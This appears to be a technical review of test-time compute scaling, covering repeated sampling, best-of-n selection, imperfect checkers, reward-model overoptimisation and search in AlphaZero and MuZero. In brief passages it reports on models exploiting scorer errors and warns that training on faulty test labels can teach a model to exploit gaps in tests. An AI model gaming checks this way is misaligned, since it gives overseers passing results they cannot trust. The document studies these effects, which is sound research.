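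Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that the very hard problems determine which power law appears. For large k, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. This is because the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and with this density their share is proportional to k^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law by writing the average over problems in terms of pk. If every problem has a success rate above some positive minimum, the unsolved share falls exponentially, not as a power law.

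The Pythia data fit this account. Schaeffer and colleagues found the exponential pattern on each of the 128 mathematics problems separately. Over the whole set, the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the unsolved share when coverage is high, fell roughly as a power law. The exponent b was 0.194 for the smallest of seven models and 0.370 for the largest. With these exponents, halving the negative logarithm takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest. They also estimated the exponents from the spread of success rates alone, and the results closely matched.

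This is good evidence that mixed difficulty causes the power laws. But the theorem describes what happens as coverage approaches 100%, and the smallest models were still far from 100% after 10,000 attempts. The power laws may also depend on how people build benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that test designers choose problems of varying difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form neat curves.

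### Shared failures

The coverage formula assumes that attempts are independent. This is nearly true for a fixed model, problem and settings, because each attempt is a new random draw. Bay and Yearick (2026) checked this in *When More Sampling Hurts* with five sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. The success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. They attributed a correlation of only about 0.0007 to the session.

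But a model that lacks a necessary idea or misreads the question is likely to fail in the same way on every attempt. Across whole benchmarks, Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between the results of two attempts at the same problem. Because of this correlation, putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, and real coverage flattens earlier. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of the mathematics problems per attempt on average. At that rate, the formula predicts 83% coverage after about six attempts, but the model needed 100.

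*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that correlation alone doesn't determine where the curve levels off. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.48. A smooth spread of success rates could produce these figures, and coverage would then eventually approach 100%. But so could a model that succeeds 62% of the time on 44% of the problems and never solves the others, which would limit coverage to 44%. The model's actual coverage reached 98% with 10,000 attempts.

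The bug-fixing results of Sunkaraneni and colleagues look more like the second case, since going from eight attempts to sixteen added only 0.2 points. For a bug with a 5% success rate, the same doubling raises coverage from 34% to 56%. So probably no more than about 1% of the bugs had success rates near 5%, and on almost all the unsolved ones the model's success rate was much lower. A language model's success rate may never be exactly zero, but one in a billion is no more useful than zero. For such bugs, the money would be better spent on raising the success rate, for example with longer attempts or a stronger model.

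### Keeping the best of many attempts

Many tasks have better and worse answers rather than right and wrong ones. For example, a program can run faster or slower. On such tasks, a perfect checker picks the best of n attempts. For most distributions of quality, the expected quality of the best attempt grows at most logarithmically with n.

The proof is short. Let X be the quality of one attempt and M(t) the average of e^(tX), for some positive t. Then

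e^(t·E[max]) ≤ E[e^(t·max)] ≤ n·M(t)

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of n positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives

E[max] ≤ (ln n + ln M(t)) / t

For a fixed t, each tenfold increase in n raises this limit by the same amount.

If quality follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, choosing the best t for each n gives a tighter limit of μ + σ√(2 ln n), which grows even more slowly than the logarithm. The exact averages are somewhat lower than this limit. The best of 10 attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. At n = 100, the limit is 3.03 standard deviations above the mean, and *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives a correction term that lowers it to 2.37.

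The proof fails for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are common enough to make M(t) infinite. For example, if the chance that quality exceeds x falls as 1/x², the quality of the best of n attempts grows in proportion to √n, so a hundred times as many attempts gives about ten times the quality. Research ideas may be distributed like this, with a few worth far more than all the others. But extra attempts will only produce this gain if the checker can recognise the exceptional ideas.

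*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of a normal distribution with results on 12 long tasks, including writing formal proofs and speeding up code for graphics chips. On each task, about 100 copies of the open model Qwen3.8-27B worked separately for 12 hours, and a program scored their solutions. If scores were normally distributed, 20 agents would get 74% of the gain from 100, and 50 agents would get 90%. The measured figures ranged across tasks from 60% to 94% for 20 agents and from 81% to 100% for 50. On a task about classifying the nodes of a graph, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. A normal distribution predicts about 70 for the best of ten, and the actual figure was 69.1.

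The normal model predicts poorly when scores are far from normally distributed. On an advertising task, some runs failed completely, which inflated the standard deviation, so the normal model predicts that the best of 100 runs would score 107 on a scale that ends at 100.

The gain from extra attempts is proportional to σ, the spread of the model's scores across attempts, so a strong model that performs consistently gains little. Wang and colleagues saw this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, which scored high and varied little from run to run.

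### One long attempt or many short ones

Parallel sampling increases the number of attempts, k, while serial reasoning can increase each attempt's chance of success, p. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time. If it can't go back and correct mistakes, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. The model would need about 1,250 attempts on average to succeed once, which is 25,000 steps if it finishes each attempt. A model that notices each mistake at once and redoes the step needs 20/0.7, or about 29, steps on average.

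Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) built a task with this structure in *Let Me Think!*. The model receives a list of links between numbered points and must work out which of two destinations is connected to the start. The route passes through junctions, each with a short path, a long path and a dead end. Small models trained to write out only the shortest route couldn't tell the paths apart, so they effectively guessed at every junction. With d junctions, the chance of guessing the whole route is 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)), which is 1 in 48 for three junctions and 1 in 768 for five. Repeated attempts improved accuracy just as the coverage formula predicts, so each extra junction required four times as many attempts. A model trained to explore and backtrack found the answer every time in a single, longer chain of reasoning.

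Very short attempts may contain no useful information. Mirtaheri and colleagues consider two separate paths of length L and assume that a model explores by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time. They prove that if the model makes no more than (L − 2)/2 lookups, it is right exactly half the time. In their experiments with larger language models, majority voting over chains that were too short didn't help.

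*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues more generally that some problems need many steps in sequence, and that parallel computation can't replace them. The argument relies on a widely held but unproven assumption in complexity theory. It also concerns the general case of each problem, and typical instances may be easier to split up.

On ordinary benchmarks, the evidence conflicts on whether sequential or independent attempts work better. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared reasoning chains that built on one another with the same number of independent chains, at equal compute, and the sequential chains scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on a set of competition mathematics problems, where the sequential chains scored 76.7% and the independent chains scored 30.0%. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*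 reports that independent attempts did better on mathematics and coding.

Both results are possible because the better choice depends on how p changes with the length of an attempt. With a fixed token budget, doubling the length of each attempt halves the number of attempts. When p is small, coverage is roughly pk, so longer attempts are better only if doubling the length more than doubles p. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens might raise p from 0.1% to 2%, because the model now has room to finish. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens might raise p from 5% to 6%, while two attempts at 5% would give 9.75% coverage. This would explain why extra turns helped first and extra attempts helped later in the *SWE-Lego* bug-fixing tests.

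Wang and colleagues found that making long sessions longer added little. On the node-classification task, the average score was 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. The better of two separate 6-hour runs scored higher than one 12-hour run, for the same compute. Two agents that worked for 6 hours and shared notes did better still, raising the average by 5.4 points.

Sharing notes helped most where single agents rarely succeeded. On a formal mathematics task, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it, because it produces one result instead of ten to choose from.

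### Searching a tree

Tree search also tends to have logarithmic returns. If there are b options at every step, looking d steps ahead means examining b^d sequences, and looking one step further multiplies the compute by b. If each extra step improves the decision by a similar amount, the total gain is proportional to the logarithm of the compute. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further takes about 35 times the compute. Alpha-beta search can, at best, skip enough sequences to reduce that factor to about √35, or 6, but the compute still grows exponentially with depth.

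A search can do better than this if the gains increase with depth, for example because it reaches a checkmate or a complete proof. It can also do better if it reliably recognises the right option at each step, because it then examines about b × d options rather than b^d sequences. For ten options and six steps, that is 60 rather than a million. The model that needed only 29 steps had this advantage because it detected every mistake immediately. Recognising correct final answers isn't enough, since a program that can verify a finished proof, for example, usually can't determine whether a partial proof will lead to a complete one.

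## Choosing among attempts: how an imperfect checker limits search

Coverage equals final accuracy only when a perfect checker picks the answer. Real checkers reject some correct attempts and accept some wrong ones. Accepting wrong ones caps final accuracy at a level that extra attempts can't raise.

### The accuracy of the first accepted answer

Suppose a model keeps trying until the checker accepts an attempt, which becomes the final answer. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, t the probability that the checker accepts a correct attempt, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. With probability pt, the attempt is correct and the checker accepts it. With probability (1 − p)f, it is wrong and the checker accepts it anyway. Otherwise the checker rejects it, and the model starts again from the same position. The first accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

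pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If a checker accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones, 29% of the answers it accepts from a model that is right 2% of the time will be correct, compared with 95% for a model that is right half the time. More retries make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. The weaker model needs 50 attempts on average to produce a correct answer, but the checker accepts one of its answers after about 14, usually a wrong one.

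Equivalently, acceptance by the checker multiplies an answer's odds of being correct by t/f, which is 20 here. The weaker model starts with odds of 1 to 49 and ends with 20 to 49. To match the other model's 95%, it would need a checker that accepts only about one wrong answer in a thousand.

If f is zero, rejecting correct attempts only adds the compute needed for more attempts. If f is above zero, halving t lowers the final accuracy as much as doubling f does.

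Extra compute can still raise the limit if it improves the checker. Requiring programs to pass a second, independent check with the same error rates would cut f from 5% to 0.25% and raise the weaker model's accuracy from 29% to 89%. Running the same tests twice would add little, because a wrong program that passed once will normally pass again.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Each exercise comes with a few tests, and extended versions of both sets add many more. The researchers used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the standard of correctness. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

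One exercise is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also rounded each number down to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For many models, accuracy among the passing programs was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so even unlimited attempts would not have let them match it. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write more fragile programs because they understand the exercises less well. They may be right, but the formula predicts the same pattern even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs for each correct one. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises, fewer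 than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

When exercises differ in difficulty, the accepted answers also get worse with each retry. Stroebl and colleagues describe the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a simple model of two difficulty levels. It succeeds 87% of the time on the easy 58% of exercises and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 exercises, these figures give:

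| Attempt | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Exercises left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 | 331 |
| 2 | 85 | 61 | 184 |
| 3 | 28 | 39 | 117 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 76 |

The first attempt settles most of the easy exercises, so most later attempts are on hard ones, where only 37% of accepted programs are correct. With unlimited attempts, final accuracy would be 72%.

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free. If it does ten times as much harm, the user shouldn't use the model at all. In a test with actual programs from four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, the best number of attempts was never above five when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good. At lower ratios, the best number was much higher for the Code Llama models, whose error rate rose more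 slowly with more attempts. The researchers could not explain this difference.

These exercises are easy for current models. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, where they fixed 64.0% to 89.4% of the bugs. If every bug had the same success rate, a checker with f = 5% would raise these figures to 97% and 99%. But there are some bugs that even a strong model almost never fixes, and for those, almost everything a faulty checker accepts is wrong.

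Tests can also reject good work. The same study found that the human developers' own patches failed the tests on four tasks in DeepSWE, a set of longer coding tasks.

### Selecting on a flawed score

Many checkers score each attempt, and the system returns the highest-scoring of n attempts, a method called best-of-n. If the scores contain random errors, more attempts still help, but by less. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 100 attempts is then, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 2.51 if the score had no errors.

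Rare, large errors are more harmful. Suppose the score is accurate except that one attempt in a thousand is of average quality but has a flaw that gives it the top score. With 10 attempts, a flawed one is unlikely to appear, and the expected quality of the selected answer is 1.5 standard deviations above average. With 100 attempts it is 2.3, with 1,000 it is 1.2, and with 10,000 it is almost zero. This is over-optimisation, in which stronger selection on a flawed score eventually favours attempts that score well because of its errors.

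The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true standard. Smaller reward models learned from its judgments and then chose among a language model's answers. As n grew, the true score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell, following

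R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection shifts the answers from the language model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of gain, and β is the damage from selecting too hard. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Because d grows slowly, from 2.4 at 1,000 attempts to 3.2 at 60,000, the decline can take a very large number of attempts to appear. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to 1,000 attempts, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

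Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the peak gain rises in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the training data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, multiplies that square root by only 1.4.

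*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the rise and fall mathematically. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score on the model's ordinary answers. Picking from n attempts makes any particular answer at most n times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the selected answer is at most nε², and its average error is at most ε√n. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 for 100 attempts. For 10,000 attempts it is 1, the largest possible error, so it no longer guarantees anything about the score's accuracy on the selected answer.

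More attempts also make it more likely that at least one answer is good. The loss from having no good answer shrinks roughly as C/n, where C is larger when good answers are rarer among the model's ordinary answers. Balancing this against the ε√n loss gives a best n that grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that the loss from best-of-n does grow in proportion to ε√n on some problems, apart from logarithmic factors.

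They also propose a more cautious method. It picks an answer at random, favouring high scores only up to a fixed limit, so further attempts can't push the expected quality below a guaranteed level. They compared it with best-of-n, which always returns the top-scoring answer, on grade-school mathematics, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 attempts per problem. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6%, and the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. The cautious method therefore seems to help mainly when the checker is bad, and in many of their comparisons the difference was not statistically significant.

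### The gap between producing and checking

Best-of-n with the same model as producer and checker relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the attempts that pass a check, minus the accuracy of all attempts. For a single problem and a checker that accepts or rejects, the formula for accepted answers gives a gap of

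p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The gap is positive only if the checker accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones. It is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, because all its attempts are then equally good. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, the share of the possible improvement that checking achieves.

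In one study, models wrote 128 answers to each question and checked their own work. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from almost any method of checking, even though some of their answers were correct. With the more reliable methods, the relative gain from checking grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. When one model checked another's answers, the gain rose with the checker's ability and fell as the answering model's ability increased, probably because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

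The type of task also mattered. On trivia questions, even a 72-billion-parameter model with 41% accuracy gained less than one point from checking, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either.

On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained from checking. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles per attempt, and checking added 17 points. The 7B version, which solved 2.1%, gained nothing. For Sudoku in general, checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. The smaller models still couldn't check the grids, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be hard for a given model to check.

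Song and colleagues also trained models on the answers those models had accepted, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but coverage with many attempts fell, possibly because the models had rejected correct answers that they rarely produced. Combining checking methods helped somewhat. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen-2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from each of three methods used alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

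These were 2023 and 2024 models without the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Current models are much better at both producing and checking answers, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. The gaps will probably still depend on the task, because checking correctness requires information that some tasks don't provide.

### Exact checkers, learned checkers and votes

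An exact checker never accepts a wrong answer. Proof checkers for formal mathematics are exact, so final accuracy there equals coverage. Test suites are only partly exact because they reliably detect the errors they test for but miss others. Even an exact checker may not help much partway through a solution. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that for some problems, deciding whether a partial solution can still succeed is as hard as solving the problem.

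Majority voting needs no checker. The model answers many times, and the system returns the most common answer. Suppose the correct answer comes up 40% of the time. If the wrong answers are scattered over many values, the correct one wins almost every time with enough votes. But if a single wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, that answer becomes more certain to win as votes are added. With more attempts, accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems where the model's most common answer is correct. Voting is least useful on problems the model usually gets wrong, which include many of the problems where search could help most.

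Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared these methods on fixed sets of attempts. Their learned checker was a language model that judged answers individually and compared them in pairs.

| Task | One attempt | Simple method | Learned checker | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8 attempts | 48.8% | 58.6% (majority vote) | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| GSM-Plus, 8 attempts | 49.1% | 66.9% (majority vote) | 75.5% | 83.6% |
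| LiveCodeBench, 5 attempts | 70.2% | 75.2% (public tests) | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| miniF2F-hard, 5 attempts | 19.5% | – | 25.0% | 32.3% |

On the mathematics problems in MATH and GSM-Plus, the learned checker did much better than voting. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, running the public tests worked as well as the learned checker and didn't require a judge. On miniF2F-hard, which asks for formal proofs, the learned checker recovered less than half of the possible gain, while a proof checker would have recovered all of it.

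Exact checkers also save compute. On Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, a learned checker and a simple program that checks plans both raised accuracy from 59.5% to 99.0%, but the method with the learned checker used about six times as many tokens in total.

The error rates explain much of the variation. On MATH, the judge accepted 94% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones, so its acceptance roughly tripled the odds that an answer was correct. Another judge, given single patches for software bugs, accepted 94% of the correct ones and 96% of the wrong ones, so its approval carried almost no information about whether a patch was correct.

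Comparing answers in pairs can help when a judge approves too many answers. As the number of attempts at each GSM-Plus problem rose from two to eight, the share of problems on which several answers tied for the judge's top score rose from 56% to 93%. Accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 62.8% when the judge scored each answer separately, but from 60.2% to 75.5% when it compared answers in pairs.

### Boosting a weak model's patches

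The idea of building a strong system from weak judgments comes from boosting, a machine-learning method of the 1990s. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) explains that boosting combines many predictors that are each only slightly better than chance. Each new predictor is trained with more emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and the final answer is a weighted vote of all the predictors. In coding agents, by contrast, each new patch usually overwrites the last one.

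Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept all of a weak model's patches and applied a similar idea to choosing among them. Suppose a judge comparing a correct patch with a wrong one picks the correct one with probability ½ + σ. If the judge repeats the comparison r times with independent results, the majority verdict is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). For σ = 0.4, 11 comparisons lower this bound to 3%, but for σ = 0.09, it takes 185 comparisons to lower it to 5%.

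In practice, repeated judgments by the same model are far from independent, because a model that misjudges a patch once will probably misjudge it again. In the experiment with GPT-5.4 nano, the patches chosen using one comparison per pair fixed 75.5% of the bugs, compared with 76.2% using three comparisons and 75.9% using fifteen.

Giving the judge more information helped more than repetition. With patches from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, a judge that saw only the bug report and the patches had σ = 0.04. Letting the judge read the rest of the project's code raised σ to 0.09 and the share of bugs fixed from 67.0% to 69.6%.

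With GPT-5.4 nano, the best selection method came within 2.6 points of coverage. For 89% of the bugs it still failed to fix, none of the candidate patches was correct.

Selection was less successful with other models. The researchers also ran a simpler method, using only pairwise comparisons, on patches from four models. It achieved 69% of the possible gain for GPT-5.4 nano, 46% for Qwen3.6-27B and 27% for Google's Gemma-4-31B. With Gemma, choosing the shortest patch worked better, fixing 62.8% of the bugs compared with 61.0%. But with another Qwen model, choosing the shortest patch fixed only 29.4%, when a random choice would have fixed 53.8%.

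A learned checker can also do worse than no checker. On CommonGen, where the model must write text that includes a set of required concepts, selection by the checker lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. The checker apparently selected answers for qualities other than the one the task measures.

### Training with and without a correctness signal

Checkers also affect how well a model learns to search. One training method teaches the model to imitate successful chains of reasoning written by people or by a stronger model. Another lets the model try problems itself and rewards it for correct answers. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*.

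In this analysis, a model has a budget of H tokens and earns one point for each token it has left after reaching the correct answer. Training uses n examples. In the worst case, imitation falls short of the best available expert by at least an amount proportional to H/√n. A method that learns from correctness labels falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n. If the token budget and the number of examples both grow fourfold, the first bound doubles and the second stays the same. The advantage of using a correctness signal therefore grows as √H when n grows in proportion to H.

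The result requires that the original model's correct solutions vary widely in length and that the model have a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its average. A set of successful demonstrations then mixes short solutions with long, indirect ones, and a model trained to imitate them learns to produce both. A model that gets feedback on its own attempts can find its better solutions and learn to produce them more often. If all correct solutions are similar, imitation can work well.

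Setlur and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task in which a small language model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens somewhere in its output. Training with a learned checker led to higher scores than imitation, and the difference grew as they increased both the token budget and the training data. They found a similar pattern on math problems with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Across a range of token budgets, a simple best-of-n search also did better than s1, a larger model trained by imitation.

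According to the theorem, both shortfalls shrink as a share of the token budget when the budget and the data grow together, though imitation's shrinks more slowly. The analysis assumes that the correctness labels used in training are accurate. Stroebl and colleagues warn that when the labels come from a faulty test suite, some wrong programs count as correct, and the model may learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

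## Search in game-playing programs

Researchers got some of their first clean measurements of how much search helps from games, because the rules determine who won, a program can play thousands of games in a day, and the researcher can set exactly how much it searches before each move. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mostly on search. It evaluated over a hundred million positions per second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Later programs needed to evaluate only a few hundred positions per move, because a neural network directed the search towards promising moves.

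### How a network guides the search

In 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and returns a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of who will win. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes the network on its own as fast but imperfect, because it guesses without checking. AlphaZero checks the guesses with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time.

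Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe the procedure for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which searches in nearly the same way. Each simulation starts from the current position and works its way down the tree. At every position it takes the move with the highest

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a number that starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with N. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected.

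When the simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. It then averages the new value into the Q of every move along the path, counting a good position for the opponent as a bad one for itself. In board games, the program repeats this 800 times, then chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one.

The policy therefore acts as the proposer and the value network as the checker. Because the value network scores unfinished games, the search can drop a bad line of play early. A test suite that works only on finished patches doesn't allow this. The value network is learned and makes mistakes, but when AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it uses the true result.

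A policy that strongly prefers one move can keep the search from ever examining a good alternative. Suppose there are two legal moves, and the preferred one keeps an average value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. MuZero starts every untried move at Q = 0. If the policy gives the other move a probability of 5%, the search first tries it after about 100 simulations. If the policy gives it 1%, this takes about 1,600, so a search of 800 simulations can't change the choice, even if the other move wins the game. During training, the program adds random noise to the policy at the current position, so the search occasionally tries such moves.

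### Search as a source of training targets

AlphaZero also uses its searches to train the network. After each game, training adjusts the policy towards the share of simulations that the search gave each move, and the value towards the game's result. If the policy gave a move a 5% probability and the search gave it 60% of the simulations, training raises the policy's probability for that move. The next search starts from better guesses and finds further improvements. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* introduced this loop with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and went on to win 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion, according to Google DeepMind (2017).

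The policy learns only from positions where the search disagrees with it. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that searches that use little compute mostly repeat the network's first preference, so they can produce many training positions with little new information about which moves are good. Some AI safety researchers call the two halves of the loop, searching and training on the results, amplification and distillation, and have proposed a similar loop for supervising advanced AI.

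Successful training has two opposite effects on how much search helps during play. A better policy already proposes the moves that search would have found, so search adds less. But a better value network makes each simulation more informative. Which effect is larger depends on the game.

### Trading training for search in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots of varying strength during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other.

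Jones used the results to calculate Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these board sizes, so Jones set its rating to zero and measured how far each snapshot was from perfect play. With the search fixed at 64 positions, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until it reached zero. Each step up in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found the same logarithmic growth in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

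Jones then took snapshots from the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 position to 512 without further training. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the search size. A very small search rarely changes the policy's first choice, a larger one replaces many bad choices, and beyond some size extra simulations seldom change the move. Snapshots that already played perfectly could not improve. Weaker ones levelled off well short of perfect play, probably because the same network that made the original mistakes also guided the search and evaluated its results.

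*PokaiTrainer* (2026) reports a similar limit for a program that plays competitive Pokémon battles. A larger search budget alone soon stopped helping, because most of it was used on alternatives that the value network couldn't use. Changing the settings to search further ahead helped. The share of searches reaching at least three turns ahead rose from 18% to 56%, though the best settings took four to six times as long.

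Training compute and test-time compute both improve play, so Jones worked out how much of each a program needs to reach a given rating on the 9×9 board. Using ten times more compute for training reduced the test-time compute needed per move by a factor of about fifteen. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position and could not be reduced further.

Jones had expected that gaining strength would take much less compute at play time than in training, and was surprised that the two rates were so close. Jones's reasoning was that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network over all the positions it might encounter. This leaves out how often people use the program, which determines which of the two takes less compute overall.

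Jones also describes a toy model from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore wins two-thirds of the time.

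In Elo terms, the toy model gives 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Jones measured a slope of 500, which would give a player with double the compute a 70% chance of winning, close to the toy model's 67%. Playing Hex may amount to picking the best strategy from a pool whose size is proportional to compute, though Jones acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence.

The toy model matches the results for training compute better than those for search by a fixed network. In the toy model, each doubling of compute brings the same gain, whereas the curves for single snapshots of a network flatten out. Extra simulations with one network aren't like fresh draws, because they keep returning to lines of play that the network already favours.

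### Where MuZero gained from searching during play

AlphaZero needs an exact simulator of the game to search. MuZero instead learns a model that predicts the rewards, values and policies that would follow from a sequence of moves, so it can also search in video games whose rules it hasn't been given. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested it on board games and 57 Atari games.

In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, though it had trained with only about 0.1 seconds, and it matched AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator. In Atari games, scores rose only slightly with search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played these games well even when it chose moves directly from its policy, without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. They also suspect that the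 learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of search in MuZero: computing training targets, choosing moves while collecting training data, and choosing moves in the final test. They switched these uses on and off in eight tasks and scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

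The median score was 46.7% with only one step of lookahead for the training targets and no search for choosing moves. Deeper search for the training targets alone raised it to 68.5%, search for data collection alone raised it to 66.7%, and using both raised it to 90.3%. Search during the final test added the last 9.7 points, so most of the benefit came from search during training.

The median hides large differences between tasks:

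| Task | Search during play | No search during play |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 |
| 9×9 Go (games won) | 72% | 40% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles solved) | 97% | 85% |
| Humanoid (making a simulated body stand) | 788 | 692 |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 |
| Cheetah (making a simulated animal run) | 886 | 840 |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 |
| Hero (an Atari game set in a mine) | 29,917 | 29,970 |

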